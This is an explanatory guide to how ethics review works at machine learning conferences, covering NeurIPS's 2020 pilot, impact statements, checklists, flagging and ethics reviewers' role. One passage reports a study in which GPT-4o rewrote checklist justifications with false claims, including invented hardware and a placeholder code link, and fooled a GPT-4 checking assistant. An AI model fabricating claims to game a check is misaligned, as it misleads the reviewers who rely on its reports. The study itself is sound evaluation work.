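# How ethics review operates at machine learning conferences

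## What is ethics review at a machine learning conference, and how did it begin?

Ethics review at a machine learning conference is a second review of a submitted paper, focused on what harm the research has done or could do rather than on its scientific merit. It usually begins when a scientific reviewer raises an ethics flag by ticking a box on the review form. Volunteers called ethics reviewers then comment on the paper's risks and suggest ways to reduce them, but they cannot reject the paper. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) piloted the procedure in 2020. The other two large general conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), now run versions of it, as do the main conferences on language processing.

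Ethics review takes place at conferences because machine learning researchers formally publish there. In most sciences, people present early results at a conference and publish the finished work in a journal. In machine learning, the conference paper is normally the finished work. Other researchers review the full text, and the conference puts it on the permanent record. Conference review is also quick; NeurIPS sent decisions on September 25, 2020 for papers submitted by June 5. Journals are secondary enough that NeurIPS (2026) runs a Journal Track, where researchers present posters on their papers from journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* notes that publications in top venues often significantly affect researchers' careers. Whoever sets the rules of conference review therefore has some influence over how people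 do research, which made conference review attractive to reformers.

### The ordinary path of a submission

Authors submit through OpenReview, a website that hosts the papers, reviews and discussion. Under the NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook, they upload a PDF with at most nine pages of content, followed by references, any appendices and a paper checklist (questions on reproducibility, ethics and impact). Review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. The organisers may desk-reject a paper that reveals its authors or exceeds the page limit, which means they turn it down without judging its scientific merit.

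The anonymity is deliberately incomplete. Authors may post a preprint, a public version of the paper under their own names, before or during review, and NeurIPS only asks reviewers not to look for it. A paper can therefore be public before anyone at the conference has read it, and can stay public if the conference rejects it.

Technical reviewers, the researchers who judge scientific merit, bid for the papers they want to read, and the organisers match them to submissions. Reviewers rate each paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality, then give an overall score from 1 to 6. Most papers in the ICLR review histories examined in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) had three to five reviewers. An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends accepting or rejecting each one. According to NeurIPS's *Refining the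 Review Cycle* (2026), the area chair's judgment largely determines the programme. Since 2026, area chairs also write a first summary of the key concerns before the authors reply.

The NeurIPS main track shares its 2026 review calendar with the datasets track, whose reviewing guidelines list the dates (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers had from May 29 to June 25 to write their reviews. Authors saw the reviews on July 22 and had five days to respond, followed by a week of discussion with the reviewers and the area chair. The reviewers and the area chair then talked for another week without the authors. Authors may report new results during the discussion period but may not upload a revised paper. Senior area chairs then compare decisions across area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the whole review, make the final decisions. In 2025 they accepted about a quarter of 21,575 main-track submissions.

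Ethics review has to fit inside this calendar. For 2026, its main period ran from July 6 to July 20, after technical reviews were due and before authors saw them. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each volunteer to take up to five papers.

Conferences differ in how much of the review process they make public. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors decide whether the reviews of rejected papers become public. ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews, which is why Nishi and colleagues studied ethics flags only at ICLR.

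### IRB approval and misconduct rules

Many researchers will already know another kind of ethics committee, the institutional review board (IRB), which approves research on human subjects at a university or company, normally before the study starts. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares IRBs with the impact statement that NeurIPS introduced in 2020, and most of the contrast also applies to ethics review. An IRB considers what a study itself may do to its human subjects. The NeurIPS requirement applied to nearly all research and also covered future consequences, including what others might do with the result. An IRB can also change a study before anyone takes part in it, whereas a conference sees only finished work.

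If a team trains a face generator on existing photographs, its IRB may find no participants to protect and have little to say. An ethics reviewer can still ask whether the people in the photographs consented and whether the generator would help someone run a misinformation campaign.

Ethics reviewers check, among other things, whether authors who worked with human participants went through their institution's review process. Where no formal process exists, NeurIPS accepts an equivalent informal one, such as review by peers. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, that year's ethics review chairs, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), explained that they did not require IRB approval because access to such boards varies greatly between countries.

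In principle, misconduct is handled separately from ethics review. Program chairs handle plagiarism and collusion (authors secretly arranging favourable reviews), and can reject every paper the offender has under consideration and inform the offender's employer. Ethics review carries no such penalties, and an author whose paper is flagged has not necessarily broken any rule.

The conferences have had trouble keeping ethics review separate from the handling of misconduct. NeurIPS listed plagiarism among the ethical issues on its 2021 review form, and reviewers flagged plagiarism for ethics review. The organisers called the listing an error. ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), also lists plagiarism among the areas of ethics expertise a reviewer can request, although under ICML's *Research Ethics* policy such flags bypass ethics review and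 go straight to the program chairs. At ICLR, one Code of Ethics covers both, and the "Code of Ethics cases" that ICLR (2024) reported were cases of plagiarism, dual submission and collusion. Anyone comparing figures across conferences has to check whether a count includes ethics concerns, misconduct or both.

### The 2018 proposal

Some computing conferences were judging the ethics of papers well before NeurIPS. Prunkl and colleagues describe several networking and measurement conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) that required IRB approval for research involving users or their data and reserved the right to make their own assessment. In the best-known case, in 2015, ACM's SIGCOMM conference considered a study that had measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent. After long debate, the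 committee published the paper with a statement at the top pointing out the controversy. These checks covered harm done during the research but not what the finished technology might do.

In 2018, Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and eleven co-authors proposed that peer reviewers require authors to discuss all reasonable impacts of their work, good and bad, and to support the discussion with evidence. The proposal grew out of discussions at the ACM's Future of Computing Academy, and they reissued it as *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They argued that computing researchers describe the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, much as if medical researchers wrote up a treatment and ignored its side effects. As a first test of which impacts were "reasonable", they suggested that authors should address any relevant harm that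 had already received significant media coverage.

Hecht and colleagues had a decent reply to the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They pointed out that researchers already accept this uncertainty when they fill papers and grant proposals with predicted benefits, and decline to predict only the harms. They also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

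They did not want conferences to become censors, so they recommended publishing even papers that would do more harm than good after allowing for future policy and research. Instead, they wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals for such work, and researchers who repeatedly chose harmful projects to suffer professionally for it.

### The 2020 pilot

NeurIPS took up the idea in 2020 and required authors to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the possible effects of their work on society. According to the call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020), the conference might also reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, a policy Hecht and colleagues had argued against.

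Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, explained the plan to VentureBeat (2020). Reviewers and area chairs would assess papers only on their technical contributions. Flagged papers would go to a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics, and final acceptance would be "contingent on the positive assessment" of that group as well. Read literally, this gave the ethics reviewers a veto. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto predicted that the new impact statements would trivialise important issues, while Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute, who would help chair the ethics review in the next two years, called the rules a step in the right direction.

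The organisers appointed Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, as ethics advisor, and he led the pilot with a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. Technical reviewers used the form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) to flag potential ethical concerns, such as methods that reinforce unfair bias or work whose primary purpose is harm or injury. A flagged paper went to the ethics reviewers only if the area chair shared the concern and the technical reviews were strong, since the organisers saw no point in assessing the ethics of papers they were going to reject anyway.

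Thirteen papers reached this stage, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds. The program chairs' account, quoted in the blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021), differs slightly from Littman's. They described a thorough assessment that also involved the original technical reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and the program chairs, which sounds more like advice than a veto. The plan may have softened over the summer, or Littman may have put it more strongly than the organisers intended. Outsiders could not tell what standard the conference had applied, as the blog's author pointed out. The author also worried about rejecting papers because people dislike their research questions.

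### From pilot to Code of Ethics

The criticism was fair, and the organisers largely conceded it. Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* that the conference had lacked public guidelines on what would count as ethically relevant, and they described 2020 as an experiment. Their committee, which included Gabriel, Raji and two legal scholars, wrote the first set. That year, the program chairs also replaced the compulsory impact statement with the paper checklist.

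In 2021, NeurIPS expanded its ethics review and gave it a different purpose. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the reviews as "meant to be educational, not prohibitive", with the aim of prompting reflection. A filter would only need to cover papers on course for acceptance, but the author of a weak paper can also learn from an ethics review, so the chairs assigned ethics reviewers to every flagged paper. This took 105 ethics reviewers, nearly five times as many as the year before. They joined the technical reviewers in discussing each paper and could talk with the authors. The program chairs and ethics review chairs handled the serious cases themselves and rejected one main-track paper.

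In 2022, ethics review at NeurIPS focused on consistency. The ethics chairs invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed. The chairs passed plagiarism cases to the program chairs. NeurIPS also released the Provisional Code of Ethics, a first draft of its code. Luccioni and colleagues repeated that the reviews were not designed to be punitive, and reported that people were still asking on OpenReview whether a technically sound paper could be rejected on ethical grounds alone. Ethics review was three years old and several papers had already been rejected this way, and the chairs held an open discussion of the question at the conference.

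In 2023, NeurIPS adopted the finished Code of Ethics, which states what the conference expects of submitted research, from the treatment of participants and data to the effects on society. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, present it alongside the older Code of Conduct, which covers professional behaviour, plagiarism and fraud. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* told reviewers to treat the Code as a minimal standard, and quoted Hecht and colleagues that researchers can no longer simply assume their work does more good than harm. By then the pool of ethics reviewers had grown to 396, according to NeurIPS (2023).

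### Other conferences

The language-processing conferences introduced ethics review at about the same time as NeurIPS and largely independently. Their parent body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), adopted the ACM's code of ethics in March 2020, and EMNLP, one of its conferences, cited the code in its call for papers that year. In 2021, a committee of 38 ethics reviewers from 22 countries read flagged papers for NAACL, the North American conference. The committee's chairs, writing for NAACL (2021), described their goals as "in the first instance pedagogical" and thought it made no sense to sort papers into ethical and unethical, though they still recommended rejecting four on ethical grounds.

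ICLR had its own Code of Ethics by the autumn of 2020, when ICLR (2020) encouraged reviewers to raise possible violations, but it was slower to develop a procedure for handling them. ICLR (2023) reported that the program chairs for the 2023 conference went through the flagged papers themselves and sent the harder ones to an Ethics Committee. They gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and made sure that any lower-scoring paper still under consideration got an ethics review before acceptance. This process was much closer to the screening of 2020 than to the educational review NeurIPS intended in 2021.

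ICML borrowed most of its approach to ethics from NeurIPS. In its 2022 *Publication Ethics* policy, it told authors to follow the NeurIPS guidelines. ICML (2023) based its paper guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist, and its current rules are adapted from the NeurIPS Code.

### What happened to the veto

NeurIPS still uses the gentler description. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS says that ethics review "is not a disciplinary or punitive process" and that the main program committee alone decides which papers to accept. Ethics reviewers therefore have no veto now, whatever Littman had in mind in 2020.

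NeurIPS still allows its program chairs to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. The 2026 handbook uses nearly the same wording as the 2020 call, but allows this only "in extreme cases". Technical reviewers can now also lower a paper's score for its ethics without any ethics reviewer having seen it. In 2020, they had to keep their rating independent of any ethical concern. On the 2026 form, a paper can receive either of the two highest overall scores only if it has no unaddressed ethical considerations, and unaddressed ones are among the examples given for the lowest score.

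## What do impact statements and checklists ask of authors, and do they work?

Reviewers looking for ethical problems in a paper start with what its authors have written about harm. NeurIPS asked for a broader impact statement in 2020 and has used a checklist since 2021. ICML has an impact statement, and the natural language processing conferences have their own checklist. Authors mostly answer briefly, and reviewers can confirm only some of what they write.

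### The broader impact statement

The 2020 statement was a separate section on the work's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", both good and bad. It did not count toward the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply to them if their paper was very theoretical. Prunkl and colleagues report that NeurIPS asked reviewers to check whether authors had addressed the subject adequately.

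NeurIPS gave authors little official help with writing broader impact statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes a short instruction in the call for papers, a few lines in an FAQ, and links to outside material such as two unofficial writing guides. It also points out that NeurIPS was inconsistent about the stakes, promising in the FAQ not to reject a paper solely because of its statement but reserving the right in the call for papers to reject on ethical grounds. An author who candidly described a serious harm could reasonably worry that a reviewer would use the description to flag the paper.

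About 9% of submissions lacked the section, and most had one of about 100 words. NeurIPS then required the section in the final version of every accepted paper.

Prunkl and colleagues describe a discouraging precedent, in which a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the environmental, health and societal risks of their projects. Very few applicants mentioned environmental effects and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, these applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

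### What authors wrote in 2020

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. Their average length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper introducing its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

Ashurst and colleagues read every statement of 60 words or fewer to find out how many authors had effectively declined to write a statement. They counted 185 refusals, or 10% of papers, though 74 of the short statements were hard to classify. The refusal rate was 25% for theory papers and 24% for optimisation, against 2% for applications and 1% for work on the social aspects of machine learning. Authors therefore seem to have used the exemption roughly as NeurIPS intended, although three quarters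 of theory papers still included a statement.

Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement. Synonyms of "strength" outnumbered those of "limitation" by about two to one. The researchers call these counts a crude proxy. An author who promises better healthcare without using a synonym of "positive", for example, adds nothing to the positive count.

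Nanayakkara and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading the statements. They took the papers in random order, grouped passages by theme, and stopped after 300 statements, when further ones added little. Some authors mentioned only benefits. Others described technical outcomes, such as a more robust system, without explaining whom they would affect. Some wrote that the consequences depended on the application and were therefore hard to discuss. A few were much more specific, and one team worked through the use of its method in parole decisions.

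Authors also tended to raise the same few issues. In the sample of 300, 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, and 19% privacy, while 10% discussed the environment and 6% labour. Deliberate misuse got less attention, judging by word counts. Across all 1,898 statements, Ashurst and colleagues found "privacy" 403 times and "malicious" 113 times.

They also cite Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

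Both teams studied the final versions of accepted papers. Authors could improve their statements after review, so the average submission probably had a worse one. It was also the first year of impact statements, and authors had few examples to copy.

### Why the checklist replaced the statement

The 2021 program chairs explained the change in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). An author survey, a workshop and discussions with other researchers had led them to conclude that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The chairs combined the impact statement and the reproducibility checklist, which NeurIPS had introduced in 2019, into a single list.

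The chairs put the checklist in the paper template, hoping that authors would notice the questions early. Authors could now discuss negative impacts wherever the discussion fit best, but it counted toward the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

Ashurst and colleagues saw an advantage in this change, because a separate section after the main text had kept the discussion of harm apart from the research. They also noted that authors could spend the extra page on another experiment, and that without a labelled section it became harder to study what authors wrote about harm.

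Authors could leave out the justifications for their answers on the 2021 checklist, and those with accepted papers could leave the checklist out of the published version. NeurIPS has since made it compulsory to justify the answers and to include the checklist in the published paper.

### The questions about harm

NeurIPS lists sixteen questions in its 2026 paper template. Most are about reproducibility and documentation, and five deal directly with harm. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A", which covers both "not applicable" and "not available", and add a justification of one or two sentences. They also point to the relevant section of the paper if they answer "yes". Technical reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers can see the answers.

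| Question | What authors report | What "N/A" means |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Ethics | Whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS Code "in every respect" | The authors have not reviewed the Code |
| Broader impacts | Whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society | The work has no societal impact |
| Safeguards | Whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse | The paper poses no such risks |
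| Crowdsourcing and human subjects | Whether the paper includes the instructions to participants and details of their pay | The research involved neither |
| IRB approval | Whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed them, and whether a board or its equivalent approved the study | The research involved neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects |

For broader impacts, NeurIPS asks authors to consider harms that could arise when a technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when people misuse it. It also tries to limit how much they must speculate. For example, authors who improve image generators should mention that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation, but those who find a faster way to train neural networks in general need not mention that someone might use it to train a deepfake generator.

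The safeguards question covers only the release of data and models. A team that describes a dangerous method but releases neither could apparently answer "N/A" and would have to address the danger under broader impacts instead.

NeurIPS tells authors that answering "no" or "N/A" on the checklist is generally not grounds for rejection, but asks them to explain any departure from its Code of Ethics or any missing discussion of impacts. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about negative impacts. However, it desk-rejects papers that omit the checklist.

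In practice, a "no" on the checklist can still hurt a paper. Reviewers take the checklist into account, and one who reads that a team has no safeguards can flag the paper for ethics review or lower its score. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably when the question is whether the paper's claims are accurate or its experiments reproducible, but it gives no such warning for the questions about harm.

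### ICML and the language-processing conferences

ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application, and to discuss those risks and explain their choices. It strongly encourages them to suggest ways to reduce the risks. Like NeurIPS, it does not require authors to cover every speculative use of a general-purpose method.

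ICML is more concrete than NeurIPS about some subjects. Authors who write about hiring algorithms should acknowledge the risk of bias and ideally analyse it, and those who use datasets containing copyrighted material should address this in the impact statement. The ICML policy has no separate requirement on safeguards for released models, but it refers authors to the NeurIPS Code, which has one.

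The ACL's conferences on natural language processing (NLP) share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review. Its Responsible NLP Research checklist is based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. All authors must report whether they have discussed their work's limitations and potential risks. The remaining questions apply only to authors who used or created artifacts such as datasets, ran experiments, worked with human participants or used AI assistants.

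ACL Rolling Review's guidance on risks is broader than NeurIPS's. It covers dual use (research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends), and authors should also consider whether their work benefits some groups at the expense of others or neglects particular languages. Approval from an ethics board does not excuse authors from discussing the effects on society, though the two are easy to confuse when one form covers both.

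Authors can answer "no" here too if they justify it. Those who systematically fail to give justifications or point to relevant sections face desk rejection, a stricter written penalty than any NeurIPS threatens for a poorly completed checklist. But authors can answer "N/A" without giving a reason, which NeurIPS does not allow.

### A worked example

Suppose a university team builds a model that copies a person's voice from ten seconds of speech. The researchers train it on podcasts collected from the web, pay 60 crowdworkers to rate how convincing the copies are, and plan to release the model. They then fill in the NeurIPS checklist.

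NeurIPS expects researchers who create a dataset from real people's data to ask for consent or explain why they could not. A team that builds a dataset from podcasts, for example, may be unable to contact thousands of speakers. If the team is careful, it answers "yes" to the checklist question about the Code of Ethics and points to a paragraph explaining this, which a reviewer can read and disagree with. If it only writes "yes, we comply", the reviewer has to know the Code and notice that the description of the data mentions neither consent nor a reason for not getting it.

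The team answers "yes" on broader impacts and points to a section about people who have lost their voices and criminals who impersonate relatives on the phone. The reviewer can confirm that the section covers both. The more important question is whether the new model makes such fraud much easier than existing tools do, and the reviewer will have to judge that from their own knowledge.

The team again answers "yes" to the question about safeguards. It will give the model only to researchers who sign a usage agreement, and it has added an inaudible watermark to the generated speech. The reviewer can assess any tests of the watermark that the paper reports, but not how strictly the team will enforce the agreement, because the release comes after the review. A skilled reader might also rebuild the model from the paper and leave out the watermark.

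The team could instead answer "no" and explain that it wants to release the model openly so that others can develop detectors. NeurIPS permits this answer, and it would probably be more useful to a reviewer than a vague "yes" because the reviewer would learn exactly what the team plans to do and why.

The team answers "yes" to both questions about human subjects. The reviewer can read the instructions to the crowdworkers and compare the stated pay with the local minimum wage, but cannot see what the team actually paid. NeurIPS tells authors not to name the institution that conducted the IRB review, because the name would reveal who they are, so the reviewer has to take the approval on trust.

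In each case, the reviewer compares one thing the authors wrote with another. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes the same objection to the reproducibility questions, because an author who has fabricated results can answer "yes" to all of them.

### How authors fill in checklists now

The best recent evidence comes from the language-processing conference EMNLP, which published the checklists of papers accepted in 2025. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) extracted 73,922 answers and justifications from 3,214 checklists, 1,809 of them from the main track. They used a language model for part of the extraction and found three errors in the 71 papers they checked by hand.

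They report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, though I would not read too much into the word "dismissed".

Only 223 main-track authors, about 12%, answered "no" when asked whether they had discussed risks, so most of the 53% apparently answered "N/A". That can be a fair answer for a paper on a topic such as sentence parsing, and ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational.

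Authors who answered "no" were supposed to give reviewers a reason, but 17% of them left the space blank. Across all the main-track questions, Jinnath and Zhao examined 2,074 "no" answers that needed a justification. They classed about 45% as inadequate because the justification was either blank (213 answers) or ten words or fewer (721). The ten-word cutoff is too harsh, as they partly concede. One of their own examples of an explanation, that the authors used the artifacts under their original licence, is eight words long and would be classed as inadequate.

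In 281 of the main-track checklists (15.5%), authors contradicted themselves by answering "no" to a general question and "yes" to a question that depended on it. Jinnath and Zhao's abstract gives 6%, but their detailed results support the higher figure. In 77 checklists the contradiction was in the section on human participants, where an author might deny having used any and then report ethics approval for collecting data from them. To prevent contradictions, Jinnath and Zhao suggest disabling the dependent questions after a "no". They would also stop authors from submitting blank justifications.

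A "yes" doesn't guarantee that a paper discusses risks either. Some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao did not measure how often this happened.

The 53% is only loosely comparable with the 10% of NeurIPS authors who declined to write a statement in 2020, because the conferences, fields and questions differ. Still, language-processing papers had some of the longest statements at NeurIPS that year. The checklist may have made it easier to say nothing, since ticking "N/A" takes less effort than writing a sentence that reviewers will read.

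Authors may also feel pressure to answer "yes". In an earlier study cited by Jinnath and Zhao, Magnusson and colleagues examined 10,405 submissions with a reproducibility checklist. They found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, and that some authors gave the same answer to every question. Better papers may earn more "yes" answers, but an author who sees the pattern has a reason to answer "yes" when in doubt.

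### Checking the answers with a language model

In 2024, NeurIPS tested whether a large language model (LLM) could help authors complete the checklist properly. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the assistant, which was built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and which authors were invited to try before the deadline. For each of the fifteen questions then on the checklist, the model received the paper, the authors' answer and justification, and the NeurIPS guidelines. It returned written comments and a score, neither of which reviewers saw. Authors saw the score as green for no significant concerns or orange for "needs improvement".

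Authors made 234 submissions covering 184 papers. Of the 63 people who completed surveys both before and after using the assistant, about 70% found it useful and about 70% planned to make changes, though they had expected more from it beforehand. Problems were described in 52 survey responses, including inaccuracy in 20 and excessive strictness in 14. One author reported that the assistant had taken a discussion of "interpretability" as a sign that the study involved human subjects.

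The complaints about strictness were justified. Every submission received an orange rating on at least eight of the fifteen questions, and more than half received one on at least twelve. Authors cannot learn much about their weak points from a tool that gives so many orange ratings.

Authors submitted 40 papers a second time, so Goldberg and colleagues could see what had changed. Authors had rewritten at least one justification for 39 of the papers and changed at least one answer for 22. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. Three authors changed their answer on broader impacts from "N/A" to "yes". In the survey, 14 authors planned to improve their justifications, while six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing. The assistant seems to have improved the checklists more than the papers, but there was no comparison group,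 so we can't tell what authors would have changed without it.

The assistant was least dependable on the Code of Ethics question. The researchers ran it several times on the same papers to see whether its scores varied less between runs than between papers. For fourteen questions, they varied significantly less. On the Code of Ethics, they varied about as much between runs as between papers, so an author could learn little from the score. The assistant's comments on that question often raised reproducibility.

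Goldberg and colleagues then tried to game their own system. They gave another model, GPT-4o, the original checklists and told it to rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. GPT-4o made three attempts at each checklist, and the researchers kept the best-scoring version of each answer. Scores rose on fourteen of the fifteen questions. Some of the new justifications were false, including a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder link presented as a code repository. The assistant gave these full marks, even though it had the paper's text to check them against.

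Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a current one would probably catch the invented hardware. It still could not verify from the paper whether an ethics board had approved a study, and authors can use the same models to write more plausible justifications. An automatic check could help authors before they submit, as this one did, but a conference that relied on it to enforce the rules would encourage authors to improve their checklist answers without improving their papers.

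### Formality or prompt for reflection

Prunkl and colleagues feared in 2021 that authors would treat ethics as a box to tick once the research was over, and that readers would feel falsely reassured when authors understated the risks. They noted that the British funding body UK Research and Innovation had dropped a similar requirement because it wanted applicants to build impact into their proposals instead of treating it separately. The short statements of 2020 and the blank justifications at EMNLP suggest that many authors did treat ethics as a box to tick.

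Defenders reply that the questions make at least some researchers think. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, some supporters of the 2020 statement said that the thinking was the most valuable part, and 16% of respondents had sought outside help. Some members of the GPT-3 team contributed mainly by analysing misuse, fairness and other ethical issues. But authors who take ethics seriously might have done the same without a requirement, and none of these studies compared authors who had to answer with similar authors who did not.

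The more practical defence is that reviewers can cite the answers. ACL Rolling Review describes its checklist as a kind of FAQ that answers questions reviewers would otherwise have to ask the authors. NeurIPS's 2023 guidelines for ethics reviewers linked their assessment of negative impacts to the corresponding checklist question. If the voice-copying team claims to have described safeguards and the section it cites contains none, a reviewer can quote the answer and ask for the missing text. NeurIPS also publishes the final checklist with the paper, so a false answer stays public under the authors' names.

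This defence works even when authors are not thoughtful, as long as reviewers read the answers. Jinnath and Zhao doubt that many reviewers have time, since checking one answer can mean reading several sections of a paper. The contradictions they found were in the published checklists of accepted papers, and anyone comparing two answers in the same section could have seen them.

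## How is a paper flagged, and who decides what happens to it?

A technical reviewer who finds an ethical problem in a paper can raise it in the review or flag the paper for ethics review. At NeurIPS, area chairs can flag papers too. Ethics reviewers only advise, and only the program chairs can reject a sound paper on ethical grounds. The other large conferences differ mainly in who looks at a flag before it reaches an ethics reviewer.

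### Raising a flag at NeurIPS

Suppose the university team with the voice-copying model submits its paper to the NeurIPS main track in 2026. On the review form, NeurIPS asks technical reviewers to flag the paper if it has ethical issues, and refers them to the Code of Ethics for guidance. Area chairs must ensure that "any questionable papers are flagged", so the paper can still get an ethics review if every technical reviewer misses the problem.

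Reviewers can also object without flagging the paper. The form has a separate question on whether the authors have adequately addressed the potential negative impact of their work, with space for suggestions. If the team had merely forgotten to report what it paid its crowdworkers, a reviewer could ask for the figure there.

NeurIPS gives more specific advice to reviewers in its datasets track. They should flag a paper only if it appears to raise an issue under the Code and they are not confident enough to judge how serious the issue is or to suggest a remedy. For example, if a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails seems to lack proper access controls, a reviewer who does not know the best practices in that field should flag it. A benchmark built from news articles, some of them racist or misogynistic, does not need an ethics review if the reviewer can point out the problem and suggest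 a fix.

Under this test, a flag is more a request for help than an accusation. A reviewer of the voice-copying paper might know which watermark tests to ask for, but not whether "we could not contact thousands of podcast speakers" is an acceptable reason for not getting consent. The consent question would justify a flag. The test's weakness is that it relies on reviewers to know the limits of their own knowledge, and a reviewer who is confident and wrong will not ask for help.

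### Who the ethics reviewers are and what they do

NeurIPS recruited ethics reviewers for 2026 through a public call in May, issued by that year's ethics review chairs, Stephanie Hyland of Microsoft Research and Emanuel Moss of Intel. Volunteers nominated themselves on an online form, and the call listed no required qualifications. Each volunteer agreed to review up to five papers during at least one of two periods in July and August.

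NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* describe the ethics reviewer's job in the most detail. They treat a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists, which the reviewer has to confirm or refute. NeurIPS expected reviewers to find no concern in some papers. Ethics reviewers also look for concerns that the technical reviewers missed, judge whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risks, and suggest further measures where appropriate, though a paper does not have to resolve a risk completely.

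NeurIPS listed eight areas of risk. Three concern the research itself: how the authors treated participants, whether they had the right to use personal or copyrighted data, and how good and representative that data is. The other five concern wider effects: threats to people's safety or security, unfair treatment of particular groups, deceit and abuse, damage to the environment, and violations of human rights. NeurIPS also asked ethics reviewers to consider whether a concern depends on cultural context, since submissions come from all over the world.

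An ethics reviewer of the voice-copying paper might accept the explanation about consent but recommend that the team let speakers have their recordings removed. They might also notice that the usage agreement does not forbid impersonation, even if the technical reviewer had asked only about consent, and recommend that it do so. The ethics reviewer could not require either change.

### From the flag to the decision

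The 2026 schedule left little time for ethics review. The main ethics review period ended on July 20, and area chairs had to finish their first summaries by July 22. Some technical reviews also came late, because area chairs could bring in emergency reviewers from July 6 to July 13. If an emergency reviewer flagged a paper on July 13, the ethics reviewers had a week to review it.

NeurIPS therefore ran an emergency ethics review period from July 22 to August 13, when requests could arrive at any point. This let reviewers act on problems that came up in discussion, but authors could join the discussion only until August 3, so a late ethics review could easily arrive after that. NeurIPS promises authors a chance to respond to any additional reviews the program chairs request after the initial response period. This presumably covers late ethics reviews, but authors might have only a few days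 to respond.

Authors, technical reviewers and the area chair can all see the ethics reviewers' comments. Authors may respond with up to 10,000 characters per review, with no attached files and generally no links. They can argue that the ethics reviewer has misunderstood the work or promise changes. The voice-copying team could promise to let speakers remove their recordings, but it could not share a revised paper at this stage.

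The 2024 guidelines asked ethics reviewers to take part in this discussion, and the 2026 handbook describes them as effectively joining the committee for that paper. The area chair then decides how much weight to give their comments. NeurIPS expects the area chair and technical reviewers to consider them, but does not specify what they should do if they disagree with the comments.

The area chair writes a final summary explaining the recommendation and goes through it with the senior area chair, who discusses the proposed decisions with the program chairs. A serious ethical problem can reach the program chairs through these meetings, and area chairs can also contact the program chairs directly about issues they cannot resolve with the senior area chair. NeurIPS reports that in the rare cases where it has rejected papers for gross violations of the Code, it gave the authors substantial guidance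 and relevant citations and invited them to revise and resubmit.

In practice, the program chairs probably do not make every decision in which ethics matters. An area chair who is undecided about the voice-copying paper could recommend rejection partly because the team responded poorly to the ethics review. The program chairs would then be confirming an ordinary rejection, and might never have to consider whether the ethical problem alone was serious enough to justify it.

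NeurIPS can also act after the decision. Anyone who suspects a violation of the Code can email a hotline, and the penalties include revoking a paper's publication status.

### What the public can see

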